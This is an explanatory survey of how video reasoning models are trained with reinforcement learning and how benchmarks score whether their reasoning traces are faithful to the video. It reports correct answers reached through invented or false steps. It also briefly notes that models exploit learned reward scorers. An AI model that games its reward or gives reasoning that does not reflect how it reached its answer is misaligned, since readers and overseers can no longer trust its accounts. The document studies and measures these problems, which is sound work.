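# Step-Level Fidelity of Reinforcement-Learned Video Reasoning Models

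## How video reasoning models are trained and what fidelity means

A video reasoning model is a multimodal language model (one that takes pictures as well as text) trained to write out reasoning about a video before it answers a question. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Many such models appeared in the spring of 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a text model that had learned to produce long written reasoning through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek's score depended on little beyond whether the final answer was correct and the output was properly formatted, and the developers of most video reasoning models adopted it.

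Video reasoning models' answers have mostly improved, but the usual score doesn't measure whether their reasoning has improved too. Anyone who reads a trace to find out why a model answered as it did, or to catch a mistake before acting on it, needs the trace to be true and relevant to the answer. *Exploring the Effect of Reinforcement Learning on Video Understanding* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found cases where a model reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, and warned that this undermines the transparency of the model's decisions.

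Most of the public evidence comes from open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. These are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for frontier systems.

### How a video reaches the model

Language models process tokens, which for text are words or fragments of words, so a video must also be converted into tokens. *Video-LMM Post-Training* (Tang, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the standard design. A vision encoder turns the pixels into lists of numbers, a connector converts those lists into the format of the model's word tokens, and the language model processes the result.

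All four of the video models introduced later build on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), its software first resizes each sampled frame so that its sides are multiples of 28 pixels. It then cuts the frame into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and groups consecutive frames in pairs. After the encoder runs, a small network merges every four neighbouring patches into one token, so each token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels across two frames. In *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (2025), a study of stroke rehabilitation, eight frames of 704 by 1088 pixels become 15,600 patches and then 3,900 tokens. Each token also carries a position code tied to real seconds. Seed1.5-VL, from ByteDance, instead puts a written timestamp before each frame. It samples one frame per second by default and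 allows at most 81,920 tokens per video, according to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025).

Training budgets are far tighter than that. *Video-R1* (Feng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) used at most 16 frames per video, each with room for 128 of the 28-pixel squares, or roughly a thousand tokens for the whole clip. For a three-minute video, that is one frame every eleven seconds. The model receives nothing from between those frames, so any sentence in its trace about what happened there is a guess. *Time-R1* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used more frames at lower resolution. It sampled two frames per second, so a 50-second video yields 100 frames, each only about 96 by 96 pixels.

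### Questions, traces and answers

Most training questions are multiple choice or numerical because their answers can be checked with a simple rule. One example in Feng and colleagues' paper comes with a video of the inside of a home. A robot facing a blue built-in bookshelf has to reach the bathroom sink, and the model must pick the right pair of turns from four options. Other tasks give the model a description, such as "the man washes dishes", and the model must return the start and end times of the segment where this happens.

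The prompt instructs the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, so that a program can extract the answer. The Video-R1 prompt also instructs the model to write an internal dialogue with expressions such as "wait" and "Hmm", and encourages self-checking. On the bookshelf question, the model writes several times that it is verifying its choice but cites nothing further from the video. Feng and colleagues take such passages as a sign that the model is re-examining evidence, but these passages are weak evidence of this because the model was prompted to write them.

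A trace consists of steps, each a separable claim or inference. A perception step, such as "The bookshelf is on the left side of the room," reports what the video shows. An inference step, such as "So I need to turn right," draws a conclusion from such reports.

### The training recipe

Training usually consists of an optional stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by the main stage, reinforcement learning. In SFT, the model learns to imitate written traces token by token. The practice comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which used thousands of readable examples as a "cold start" before reinforcement learning. For video, other models usually write the traces. Feng and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. In *VideoRFT*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used several models in sequence. GPT-4o-mini described the video in text, a text-only reasoning model such as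 DeepSeek-R1 reasoned from the description alone, and Qwen2.5-VL then compared the result with the footage and corrected it. As a final filter, they discarded traces that ended in the wrong answer to questions with a clear answer key, so these examples were selected by outcome even before reinforcement learning.

Researchers disagree about how much the cold start helps. When Feng and colleagues skipped it, accuracy on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial questions about videos, fell from 34.6% to 31.8%. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *VideoAuto-R1*, went straight to reinforcement learning after finding that SFT on the same Video-R1 traces made the base model worse. The two results are compatible, because SFT alone gave no consistent improvement in the Video-R1 experiments either. Both experiments measured answer accuracy, not whether the traces improved.

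The main training stage is reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, meaning one that a rule can compute. The model receives an accuracy reward for a correct answer and a format reward for using the tags properly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that DeepSeek avoided using a trained neural network as the scorer because models under heavy training learn to exploit such scorers.

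The algorithm is nearly always Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. For each question the model generates a group of G responses. Each response *i* gets a reward *r*, and from the rewards comes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training then raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in responses with a negative one. To keep training stable, clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference version of itself. Older methods needed a second network to estimate how good a response was. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory.

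### What an answer reward does to a false step

In an invented clip, a cook tips chopped onion into a pan at second 8, picks up a wooden spoon and starts stirring at second 12. Nothing else is on the stove. The question is what the cook does right after adding the onion: (A) adds salt, (B) stirs, (C) puts on a lid, (D) turns off the heat.

The model generates four responses. The first describes the onion and the spoon and answers B. The second gives the same description and answer but adds that a kettle is boiling on the back burner. The third reports the onion correctly, mistakes the spoon for a salt shaker and answers A. The fourth guesses C. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. Adding a format reward of 1 to all four doesn't change the advantages, because the mean rises by the same amount.

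The video contains no kettle, yet every token of the sentence about the kettle receives +1, just like the true sentences around it. The accurate description of the onion in the third response receives −1 because that response gives a wrong answer.

Over thousands of questions, some of the effect seen in a single group averages out. Suppose half of all responses contain an invented object. If those responses are right as often as the rest, training makes the false sentence neither more nor less common on average. If they are right 40% of the time and the others 60%, the false sentence gets an average advantage of about −0.2 and slowly becomes rarer. An outcome reward therefore corrects a step only to the extent that getting the step right helps to get the answer right. That link can be weak, because the model can guess among four options and draw on what it already knows about kitchens.

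When all responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *FrameGRPO* (October 2026), which still builds on GRPO, traces part of this problem in video to all responses in a group using the same frames. If those frames miss the relevant moment, none of the responses can draw on it.

The alternative is a process reward, which scores the intermediate steps. *DeepSeekMath* also defined a version of this. A separate model scores each step, the scores are normalized across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of its own step and all later ones. Suppose the kettle response has three steps, true, false and true, and that half the steps in the group are true. The normalized scores are +1, −1 and +1, so the advantages are +1 for the first step, 0 for the kettle step and +1 for the last. The false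 step is neither reinforced nor penalized, because the +1 from the true step after it cancels its own −1.

In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, process rewards led to higher accuracy than answer-only GRPO. *GRPO-VPS* (2026), also on text mathematics, reports higher accuracy and shorter outputs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The accuracy gains are again measured on answers. Process rewards also need someone or something to judge the steps, and those judgements are noisy. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a set of reasoning steps that trained annotators marked by hand. For video, the judge would have to check the steps against the footage as well as check their logic.

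### Four models that researchers keep testing

Four open models recur in the experiments on fidelity: Video-R1, Time-R1, VideoRFT and VideoChat-R1 (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025). All four start from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

| Model | Written traces for SFT | Data for reinforcement learning | Rewards besides format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-R1 | 165,000 | A pool of 260,000 questions, more than half of them about still images | Correct answer; bonuses for frame order and length |
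| VideoChat-R1 | None | 18,031 samples: locating events, tracking objects, answering with a supporting time span | Correct answer; overlap with the true span or box |
| Time-R1 | Optional, a small set | 2,500 samples of locating events | Overlap with the true span, adjusted for timestamp errors |
| VideoRFT | 102,000 | A pool of 310,000 questions | Correct answer; match between description and frames |

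Video-R1's order bonus is meant to make the model use the sequence of events. During training, the model answers each question with the frames in order and again with the frames shuffled. If the share of correct answers is at least as high with ordered frames, every correct response earns an extra 0.3. Correct responses between 320 and 512 tokens long earn a further 0.2. Neither bonus depends on whether the reasoning steps are true. In the kettle example, the order bonus would have no effect, because rewards of 1.3, 1.3, 0 and 0 normalize to the same advantages as the rewards without the bonus. By the printed formula, the order bonus can only matter when a group contains more than two reward levels. Feng and colleagues nevertheless report better accuracy than with plain GRPO on all six of their benchmarks. Their judge model (a language model that scores another's output) also found temporal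 reasoning in 75.0% of responses, compared with 60.2% without the bonus. But the judge only had to check whether a response engaged with time at all, so it would have passed a trace with the events in the wrong order.

VideoChat-R1 and Time-R1 base the reward on the overlap between the predicted and true time spans, divided by the total time the two cover. Time-R1 multiplies this by penalties for missing the start and the end. If the true span is the whole of a 30-second video and the model returns seconds 10 to 25, plain overlap gives 0.5 and the adjusted reward is 0.28. These rewards are finer than a right-or-wrong score and teach the model where things happen, but they depend only on the span in the final answer. Time-R1 keeps the vision encoder frozen during training, so the model can only learn to make better use of the encoder's output.

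VideoRFT is the only one of the four with a reward for what the trace contains. Its developers noticed that traces tend to restate the question before describing the video, so they score a fixed stretch of text after the first full stop. SigLIP, a model that represents text and images in a common space, measures how similar this text is to the average of the sampled frames. This similarity score counts toward the reward only if the answer earned some accuracy reward. The score reflects the gist of the description, since averaging the frames discards their order. Mentioning a kettle that isn't there in an otherwise good description of a kitchen would probably lower the score very little. Adding this reward to the answer and format rewards raised accuracy on all six benchmarks, but applying it regardless of the answer's accuracy lowered accuracy on two of them. For the traces themselves, the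 paper shows that the similarity score rises during training, which is expected because training rewards it.

### What fidelity means

People who ask whether a trace is "faithful" can mean quite different things. Step-level fidelity is an umbrella term for four of them:

- *Step correctness*: each step is true of the video and follows from what precedes it.
- *Think-answer consistency*: the trace concludes or supports the answer the model finally gives.
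- *Visual grounding*: the steps refer to things that are in the video, at the time and place stated.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer would change if someone changed or removed the trace, or the evidence it cites.

Back in the kitchen, consider this invented trace:

> At second 8 the cook tips the onion into the pan. A kettle is boiling on the back burner. At second 12 the cook picks up a wooden spoon and stirs. So the next action is stirring. Answer: B.

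The trace is consistent, since its steps support stirring and its answer is B. It fails on step correctness and grounding because of the kettle. If the kettle were removed and the final answer changed to A, every step would be true and grounded, but the steps would contradict the answer. Chen and colleagues found such mismatches in a model trained on outcome rewards alone, and later work has measured how consistency falls under this training.

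Correctness and grounding are harder to separate, but a step can have one without the other. "At second 12 the cook uses the wooden spoon to scrape the pan clean" refers to a real object at the right moment but describes it falsely. "Onions burn if nobody moves them, so a cook will stir" contains no false claim about the clip, but no observation of it either. Similarly, in Video-R1's bookshelf trace, the reason given for turning left at the bathroom door is that the sink "is typically located on the left side of the bathroom", which is a claim about bathrooms in general.

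The four properties also call for different tests. A reader or a judge model can check consistency without the video. Checking correctness and grounding requires the footage or reference steps prepared from it. Causal dependence can't be determined from the text alone. The kitchen trace without its kettle is correct, grounded and consistent, but the model might still have picked B from the wording of the question, since people usually stir onions in a pan. To test for dependence, an experimenter has to delete or alter the trace, or cut the frames it cites, and see whether the answer changes. Dependence alone doesn't make a trace good, since the wrong answer in the response that mistook the spoon for a salt shaker may well have depended completely on the trace.

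## Scoring written steps against reference steps: VCR-Bench and similar tests

Developers often infer better reasoning from better answers. *ReWatch-R1* (2025), for example, reports that reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on video reasoning benchmarks from 33.25% to 35.51%, and concludes that this stage made the reasoning more logical and better grounded in fact. The accuracy gain can't establish that, because a response can describe an object that isn't in the video and still earn full marks. A direct test needs correct reference steps for each question, a method for comparing a model's trace with them, and scores for the same model before and after training. Several benchmarks now provide the references and the method, but before-and-after scores are much harder to find.

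### How VCR-Bench turns a trace into a score

For *VCR-Bench*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,034 questions about 859 videos from existing datasets. Half the questions are multiple choice and half are open-ended. Nearly half the videos last a minute or less. The questions cover seven kinds of task, from counting events to explaining a plot to marking an object's position in a frame. Few are easy to guess from the text alone. GPT-4o got 46.9% right with the video and 9.8% without it.

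Each question comes with a reference solution, which Gemini 2.0 drafted and people checked. The solutions contain 4,078 steps, or about four per question. Of these, 2,789 are perception steps and 1,289 are inference steps.

The scoring method builds on *MME-CoT* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about still images. GPT-4o acts as the judge and makes two passes. In the first, it goes through the reference steps and decides whether the model's response contains each one with the details right. The share it finds is the recall. In the second pass, it splits the response into separate steps and labels each as correct, wrong or irrelevant. Precision is the share of correct steps among those labelled correct or wrong:

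$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\text{matched reference steps}}{\text{all reference steps}} \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{correct steps} + \text{wrong steps}}$$

The final step score, F1, combines the two and lies closer to the lower one:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

Suppose the reference has four steps and the response contains three of them. Recall is 3/4, or 0.75. The response has six steps, of which three are correct, one is wrong and two are irrelevant. Precision is 3/(3 + 1), also 0.75, and so is F1. The calculation leaves out the two irrelevant steps, so adding ten more would not change the score. *MMBoundary* (2025), which scores reasoning about images, divides by all the steps a model writes. By that rule, precision would be 3/6, or 0.5, and F1 would fall to 0.6.

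Leaving irrelevant steps out of the precision score makes sense when they are harmless padding. In one example from the VCR-Bench paper, a Gemini model's response begins with an instruction to watch the video carefully. The judge marks this step as redundant, and the response still gets a precision of 3/3.

But the same rule leaves some invented details unpenalized. The judge is given the question, the correct answer, the response and the reference steps, but not the footage. A reference solution for the cooking clip would mention the onion, the spoon and the stirring, and there would be no reason to add that the clip has no kettle. The sentence about the kettle contradicts nothing in the reference, so the judge would probably call it irrelevant, and the trace would get perfect precision. VCR-Bench therefore measures step correctness and visual grounding only for details that the reference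 covers.

The judge's instructions are more lenient than the paper's definition, which treats any step absent from the reference as irrelevant. Under the prompt, GPT-4o should count such a step as a match if its logic is valid, it doesn't contradict the reference, and it helps solve the problem. If both irrelevant steps in the example met these conditions, precision would rise to 5/6 and F1 to 0.79. Good reasoning that the reference left out can then receive credit, but so can plausible inventions, because the judge can't distinguish them from true observations.

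Recall has no such protection, so it can penalize valid reasoning that differs from the reference. A model might solve the onion question by elimination, reasoning that no salt or lid appears in the clip and the flame stays on, so the cook must be stirring. Every step is true and the conclusion follows. But if the reference lists the onion, then the spoon, then the conclusion, the response matches only the conclusion. Its recall is 1/3, and its F1 is 0.5 even with perfect precision.

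*VCRBench* (2025), without the hyphen, is a different benchmark from VCR-Bench. It tests whether models can put the actions of a procedure in order, so its "step accuracy" measures the correctness of answers rather than of reasoning.

### Wrong steps behind right answers

Step scoring can still catch errors when the final answer is correct. One VCR-Bench question asks how many news anchors appear in a video. There are two, a man at the start and a woman who appears in the studio around 2:10. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the large version of the model behind Video-R1, identified the man but missed the woman. It then mistook a man in a blue suit speaking in a warehouse for a second anchor and answered "two". The errors cancelled out and the answer earned full credit, although the response contains at most one of the three reference steps.

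In another case, the same model had to identify where a cat spends most of its time. Its reasoning had the cat on a robot's thigh from the beginning, but the cat lies on a stool for the first 18 seconds. The cat later moves to the thigh and stays there for well over a minute, so the false step did not affect the answer.

Qi and colleagues scored 19 models, all from early 2025 or before. The best, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, got 62.8 on steps and 56.7 on answers. A selection of the results follows, all on a scale of 0 to 100:

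| Model | Perception steps (F1) | Inference steps (F1) | All steps (F1) | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59.9 | 68.9 | 62.8 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.5 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 53.8 | 54.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.3 | 46.7 | 50.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.8 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 30.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 19.9 | 40.4 | 27.3 | 32.5 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 12.9 | 36.6 | 21.2 | 33.0 |

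The last two columns aren't directly comparable. About 14% of the questions ask for an object's position at a given moment, and nearly every model fails almost all of them. The o1 model scored 0% on these questions, which lowers its answer score, but a response can still earn credit for individual steps.

Fourteen of the 19 models scored lower on perception steps than on inference steps. The averages were 33.5 for perception and 42.5 for inference. Qi and colleagues conclude that extracting information from the video is the main bottleneck. However, the separate recall and precision figures suggest that some models may have extracted more than they wrote down. InternVideo2.5 got 98.4% of its perception steps right, counting only those the judge could mark right or wrong, but they covered only 6.9% of the reference steps. LLaVA-Video-7B typically wrote one or two steps per answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B,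 the starting point for all four video reasoning models described earlier, is one of the five models that scored higher on perception.

Reinforcement learning that makes a model write more will tend to raise its recall, even if its sentences are no more reliable than before, and the scoring does not penalize irrelevant additions. Video-R1's length bonus could have this effect. A higher F1 after training is therefore good evidence of better steps only if precision has not fallen.

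### What the correlation with accuracy can show

Step scores and accuracy have a correlation of 0.89 across the 19 models. Qi and colleagues say this confirms that their scoring is valid and that better steps lead to better answers.

Part of the correlation is built into the scoring. The judge counts the final answer as an inference step, and the reference solutions printed in the paper end with the answer. Suppose the reference has four steps and a model also writes four: two correct observations, a false one and a wrong conclusion. Recall and precision are both 2/4, so F1 is 0.5. If a lucky guess makes the conclusion correct and the other steps stay the same, recall and precision rise to 3/4 and F1 rises to 0.75.

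Much of the rest comes from the wide range of models. Stronger models tend to have more parameters and better training data, which help with both steps and answers. At the other end, two open models got fewer than 8% of the answers right and also scored very low on steps. Leaving out these two and the five proprietary models lowers the correlation from 0.89 to about 0.36 among the remaining 12. Correlations usually shrink when the range narrows, but among open models of broadly similar ability, one score is a weak predictor of the other.

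Even a perfect correlation across models wouldn't show how training changes any one of them. Suppose rewarding correct answers taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to guess better, raising its accuracy from 30% to 36% while its step score stayed near 38. On a plot of all the models, it would be close to Aria, which has a step score of 33.5 and an accuracy of 38.2, and the correlation would hardly change. The correlation is compatible with training that improves both scores, improves only the answers, or improves the answers while making the steps worse. Researchers have to score the same model before and after training to find out which happens.

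### Searching for matched scores

VCR-Bench reports a score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before reinforcement learning, but none for a video model trained with reinforcement learning from that base. A search of later papers found no VCR-Bench step scores for Video-R1, VideoChat-R1, Time-R1 or VideoRFT. Feng and colleagues compared the three relevant models (the base, the SFT version and the final Video-R1), but their benchmark results for these models cover only the answers.

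Comparing a base model's score from one paper with a trained model's score from another would be risky. *Watching Itself Watch* (2026) tested many video models under a single protocol, and its results differed from the published ones because the original evaluation settings varied so much. Video-R1's evaluation code for one benchmark also failed to pass the video to the model for some questions.

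*VRBench* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses much longer material, with 960 narrative videos averaging 1.6 hours. Graduate students wrote its 8,243 questions and 25,106 timestamped reference steps, starting from GPT-4o drafts. The scoring is coarser than in VCR-Bench because the judge, DeepSeek-V3, rates the whole chain of reasoning instead of individual steps. Logical coherence and similarity to the reference each make up 40% of the score, and factual accuracy and clarity make up 10% each. For questions about future or hypothetical events, which can have several good answers, the judge does not score similarity, and coherence counts for 80%.

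These weights make the score a poor measure of whether steps are true. A chain with full marks for coherence and clarity, half marks for similarity and none for factual accuracy would get 70 out of 100, which is higher than the best model's average of 65.9.

Yu and colleagues also had people rate responses to 300 questions. The judge and the human raters ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.8. This supports using the judge to compare models, but it is weaker evidence that the judge scores a particular trace correctly.

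Several models in the VRBench results were trained with reinforcement learning, including MiMo-VL-7B-RL, which scored 63.4 on answers and 37.6 on reasoning. The table doesn't include its base model or those of the similar models Keye-VL and Kimi-VL. It does include Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 69.6 on answers and 43.4 on reasoning, but none of the four models trained from it.

The table contains one matched pair of video models, LongVA-7B and LongVA-7B-DPO. The second was further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two given responses. Its answer accuracy was almost the same (67.9% compared with 67.8%), but its reasoning score was higher (36.8 compared with 32.5). Step and answer scores can evidently change separately. But DPO doesn't use GRPO or a verifiable reward, so this comparison doesn't measure their effects.

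Two text models allow a closer comparison of training methods. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, mainly with reinforcement learning. On VRBench, R1 and the standard DeepSeek-V3 received written summaries instead of the videos. R1 scored 64.2 on answers and 50.1 on reasoning, compared with 64.8 and 47.3 for V3. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the standard V3 also had further training after the base stage. V3 was also the judge, though any bias towards its own writing would have made R1's gain in reasoning look smaller. Because neither model saw any frames, the result doesn't show whether training improved perception.

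***MINERVA***, by Nagrani, Menon and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Columbia University, uses reference reasoning written entirely by people. Each of its 1,515 questions has five answer options and a reference trace, and the traces average 92 words and four timestamps. Graders give a model's trace four ratings, each on a three-point scale, for whether the model perceived things correctly, found the right part of the video, reasoned logically, and included all the necessary steps.

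The paper gives examples of right answers with bad reasoning. One question was what colours the aliens in a video speak in. One model wrote that the video was entirely about Scrabble and contained no aliens. It chose option E, apparently treating it as the option for a question based on a false premise, but E was "green and red", the correct answer. Another model counted passing cars in a part of a video more than six minutes too late and still reported the correct total of 11.

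Models with similar accuracy also had quite different traces. Qwen2.5-VL, VideoLLaMA3 and InternVideo2.5 all answered between 35% and 36% of the questions correctly, but Qwen2.5-VL was far better at finding the relevant moments. This is more evidence that accuracy can't replace step scores. But MINERVA's published results don't compare a reinforcement-trained video model with its base model, and later work doesn't necessarily use the reference traces for scoring. *VLX-VR* (2026) chose MINERVA partly for its reasoning annotations, yet its main measure is multiple-choice accuracy.

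Nagrani and colleagues were also more cautious about automatic judges. They compared a language model's ratings with human ratings of 200 traces and found correlations above 0.3 on each of the four qualities. A correlation of 0.3 is weak, because it means one set of ratings accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. Showing the judge the video along with the reference slightly reduced the agreement, possibly because the judge missed the relevant details among all the frames. So giving the VCR-Bench judge the footage might not be enough for it to detect the missing kettle.

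*V-REX* (2025) argues that judge models are too unreliable for benchmarks. It instead breaks each visual problem into smaller questions whose answers can be scored separately. This gives clearer results, but it tests whether a model can carry out steps that someone else has laid out, which might be quite different from the steps in the model's own trace.

One further comparison seems to show both accuracy and reasoning quality improving. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (2026) reports that LLaVA-Video got 44% of answers right on unaltered videos and scored 3.12 for reasoning quality. LLaVA-Video-R, which appears to be its reasoning-trained version, got 48% and 3.32. Both gaps were larger on degraded videos. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would give, because the two models may differ in more than training method and data.

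### One base model on Vad-Reasoning-Plus

The most useful matched scores come from a narrower test. In *Advancing Adaptive Multi-Stage Video Anomaly Reasoning*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Vad-Reasoning-Plus from normal footage and videos of unusual events such as crimes, traffic accidents and animal attacks. Each of the 438 test videos has three multiple-choice and three open-ended questions, which ask what is visible, what is abnormal and why, and what someone should do about it. Two proprietary Qwen models produced the reference reasoning, which other language models and then human experts checked.

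A judge model rates each trace for reasonability, detail and consistency. As in VRBench, the judge rates whole traces rather than counting correct steps. "Consistency" here means logical consistency, which is broader than the think-answer consistency measured in *Video-R2* (2025) and other work.

Huang and colleagues tested Video-R1 and VideoChat-R1 on this benchmark. They also trained the same base, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in several ways. The table converts all scores to a scale of 0 to 100:

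| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Reasonability | Detail | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 89.8 | 76.2 | 66.3 | 70.4 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 91.6 | 75.6 | 64.6 | 70.6 |
| Video-R1 | 91.6 | 77.5 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| Base + reinforcement learning | 94.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 73.0 |
| Base + SFT | 95.8 | 87.4 | 79.9 | 80.0 |
| Base + SFT + reinforcement learning | 96.4 | 87.6 | 82.6 | 82.0 |

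Video-R1 and VideoChat-R1 each answered about 24 more of the 1,314 multiple-choice questions correctly than the base model, a gain of 1.8 percentage points. Their reasoning hardly improved. VideoChat-R1 was slightly worse on reasonability and detail, and slightly better on consistency. Video-R1 gained 3.8 points on detail, possibly because of its length bonus, but only 1.3 on reasonability, and it lost 0.3 on consistency. The tables don't give error margins, so changes of a point or less mean little. Neither model had trained on this benchmark's data, so the comparison also tests how well their training carries over to unfamiliar questions.

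When Huang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, using data from their own benchmark, accuracy rose by 4.2 points. The reasoning scores rose by less, with reasonability up 1.9, detail up 0.7 and consistency up 2.6.

Besides the usual format and accuracy rewards, Huang and colleagues used three others. One is for including the stages of reasoning that a question calls for, and another is for estimating the level of risk. The third tests the evidence. If the model calls a video abnormal, the training program cuts out the segment the model identified and asks again, and the model earns the reward if its verdict changes to normal. Given this extra guidance about the reasoning, the small gains are rather surprising.

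SFT had a much larger effect, raising accuracy by 6.0 points and the three reasoning scores by 9.6 to 13.6 points. Some of this gain may be a matter of style, because SFT taught the model to imitate traces with the same three-part structure as the references. A standard measure of similarity in meaning between the model's traces and the references rose from 0.843 to 0.950 with SFT, but only to 0.846 with reinforcement learning. A judge could well score a trace higher for having the expected form, even if its claims about the video are no more accurate.

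Huang and colleagues also counted how often the reasoning and the answer were both right. Video-R1 got both right in 19.5% of cases and only the answer right in another 27.9%, so about 59% of its correct answers came with faulty reasoning. The equivalent figure was 66% for VideoChat-R1 and 13% for Vad-R1-Plus, the model trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning on this benchmark. Without a figure for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, we can't tell whether training reduced or worsened this problem in Video-R1 and VideoChat-R1.

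The count doesn't always agree with the judge's ratings. The "thinking" version of Kimi-VL, which reasons at length, got higher ratings for reasonability, detail and consistency than the ordinary version. Yet 82% of its correct answers came with faulty reasoning, compared with 52% for the ordinary version. Whichever measure is more accurate, a modest change in either is weak evidence for claims about training.

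Formatting can also distort the results. Huang and colleagues checked whether models named the right category of event, which had to go between special tags. Video-R1 scored 47.6% and VideoChat-R1 78.4%. But six different models all scored exactly 46.5%, which suggests that a model gets this score by default if it never supplies a usable category. Video-R1's low score may therefore reflect its use of tags more than its understanding of the videos.

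A separate experiment comes closest to isolating ordinary GRPO, with rewards for only the format and the answer. The resulting model scored 94.1 on multiple-choice accuracy, 84.9 on reasonability, 74.6 on detail and 72.5 on consistency. It appears to have started from the SFT model, because adding all three special rewards gives the same accuracy and reasoning ratings as the last row of the table. If so, ordinary GRPO lowered all four scores compared with SFT alone, including accuracy by 1.7 points and consistency by 7.5. The two experiments report different scores for some open-ended answers from what should be the same final model, so differences in set-up may explain part of the decline. Adding only the reward that tests the evidence raised consistency to 77.3, still below the SFT model's 80.0. Consistency reached 82.0 only with all three special rewards.

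## Supervised and reinforcement training on the same videos: SEED-Bench-R1

The experiments on anomaly videos compared SFT and reinforcement learning from one base model, but the reinforcement learning used extra rewards, and the starting point of one run was uncertain. SEED-Bench-R1, a benchmark from the University of Hong Kong and the Chinese company Tencent, allows a cleaner comparison. Its developers trained the same base model with either SFT or plain GRPO on the same number of questions, and examined some of the traces as well as the answers.

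Chen and colleagues made this comparison twice. The first study, published in March 2025, used Qwen2-VL-7B as the base model. In June, *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It also measured how often the trace supported the answer and proposed a training method to increase that rate. A revised version (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adds detail about the training and the judge.

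### Predicting the next action

Each question comes with a first-person video of someone partway through a task and a still image of what the person sees now. The model must choose the next action from four options. In one example, the person is taking measurements around a room, and the options are to flip some papers, pick up a level, take papers out of a pocket or mark a point on the wall. The correct answer is to mark the wall.

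The correct answer is the action the person took next in the original recording, and the wrong options are other actions from the same recording. All four options are therefore likely to belong to the task, so the model has to work out how far the task has progressed.

The 50,269 training questions use Epic-Kitchens, a collection of videos from home kitchens. The test questions have three levels of distance from this material:

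- *Level 1* has 2,432 questions from the same collection, with familiar kitchens and tasks.
- *Level 2* has 923 questions about similar household tasks in unfamiliar kitchens, from a collection called Ego4D.
- *Level 3* has 1,321 questions, also from Ego4D, which add work, hobbies and recreation to daily life.

The training data and the first two levels come from *EgoPlan-Bench* (2023), and level 3 comes from *EgoPlan-Bench2* (2024). To prevent guessing in *EgoPlan-Bench2*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues removed questions that GPT-4 could answer from the text alone, and avoided final images from which another model could predict the next action. They also kept a question only if human annotators reached the recorded answer. Random guessing gives 25%, and GPT-4V, the best of the 21 models they tested, got 32.63%.

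Nobody checked the training questions in this way. Some probably have two or three sensible next actions, but only one earns a reward.

SFT and GRPO each used 6,000 of these questions, with at most 16 frames per video plus the image of the current view. The 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL wrote the traces for SFT, and the developers filtered them by rejection sampling, which usually means discarding traces that end in a wrong answer. The two methods did not use the same amount of computing. In the June study, GRPO generated eight responses per question and took about eight hours on four processors, while SFT took 50 minutes.

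### Better answers in both studies

| Study | Training | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, Qwen2-VL-7B | None (base) | 34.79 | 34.02 | 31.57 |
| | SFT | 43.79 | 44.10 | 38.15 |
| | GRPO | 46.01 | 50.16 | 44.89 |
| June 2025, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None (base) | 38.4 | 40.1 | 31.3 |
| | SFT | 46.2 | 46.3 | 42.7 |
| | GRPO | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 |

GRPO gave more accurate answers than SFT at every level in both studies. In the March study, its lead grew as the test data became less like the training data, from 2.2 points at level 1 to 6.1 at level 2 and 6.7 at level 3. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that GRPO generalizes better. GRPO also led on LongVideoBench, a separate benchmark, scoring 43.4% compared with 40.0% for SFT and 32.9% for the base model.

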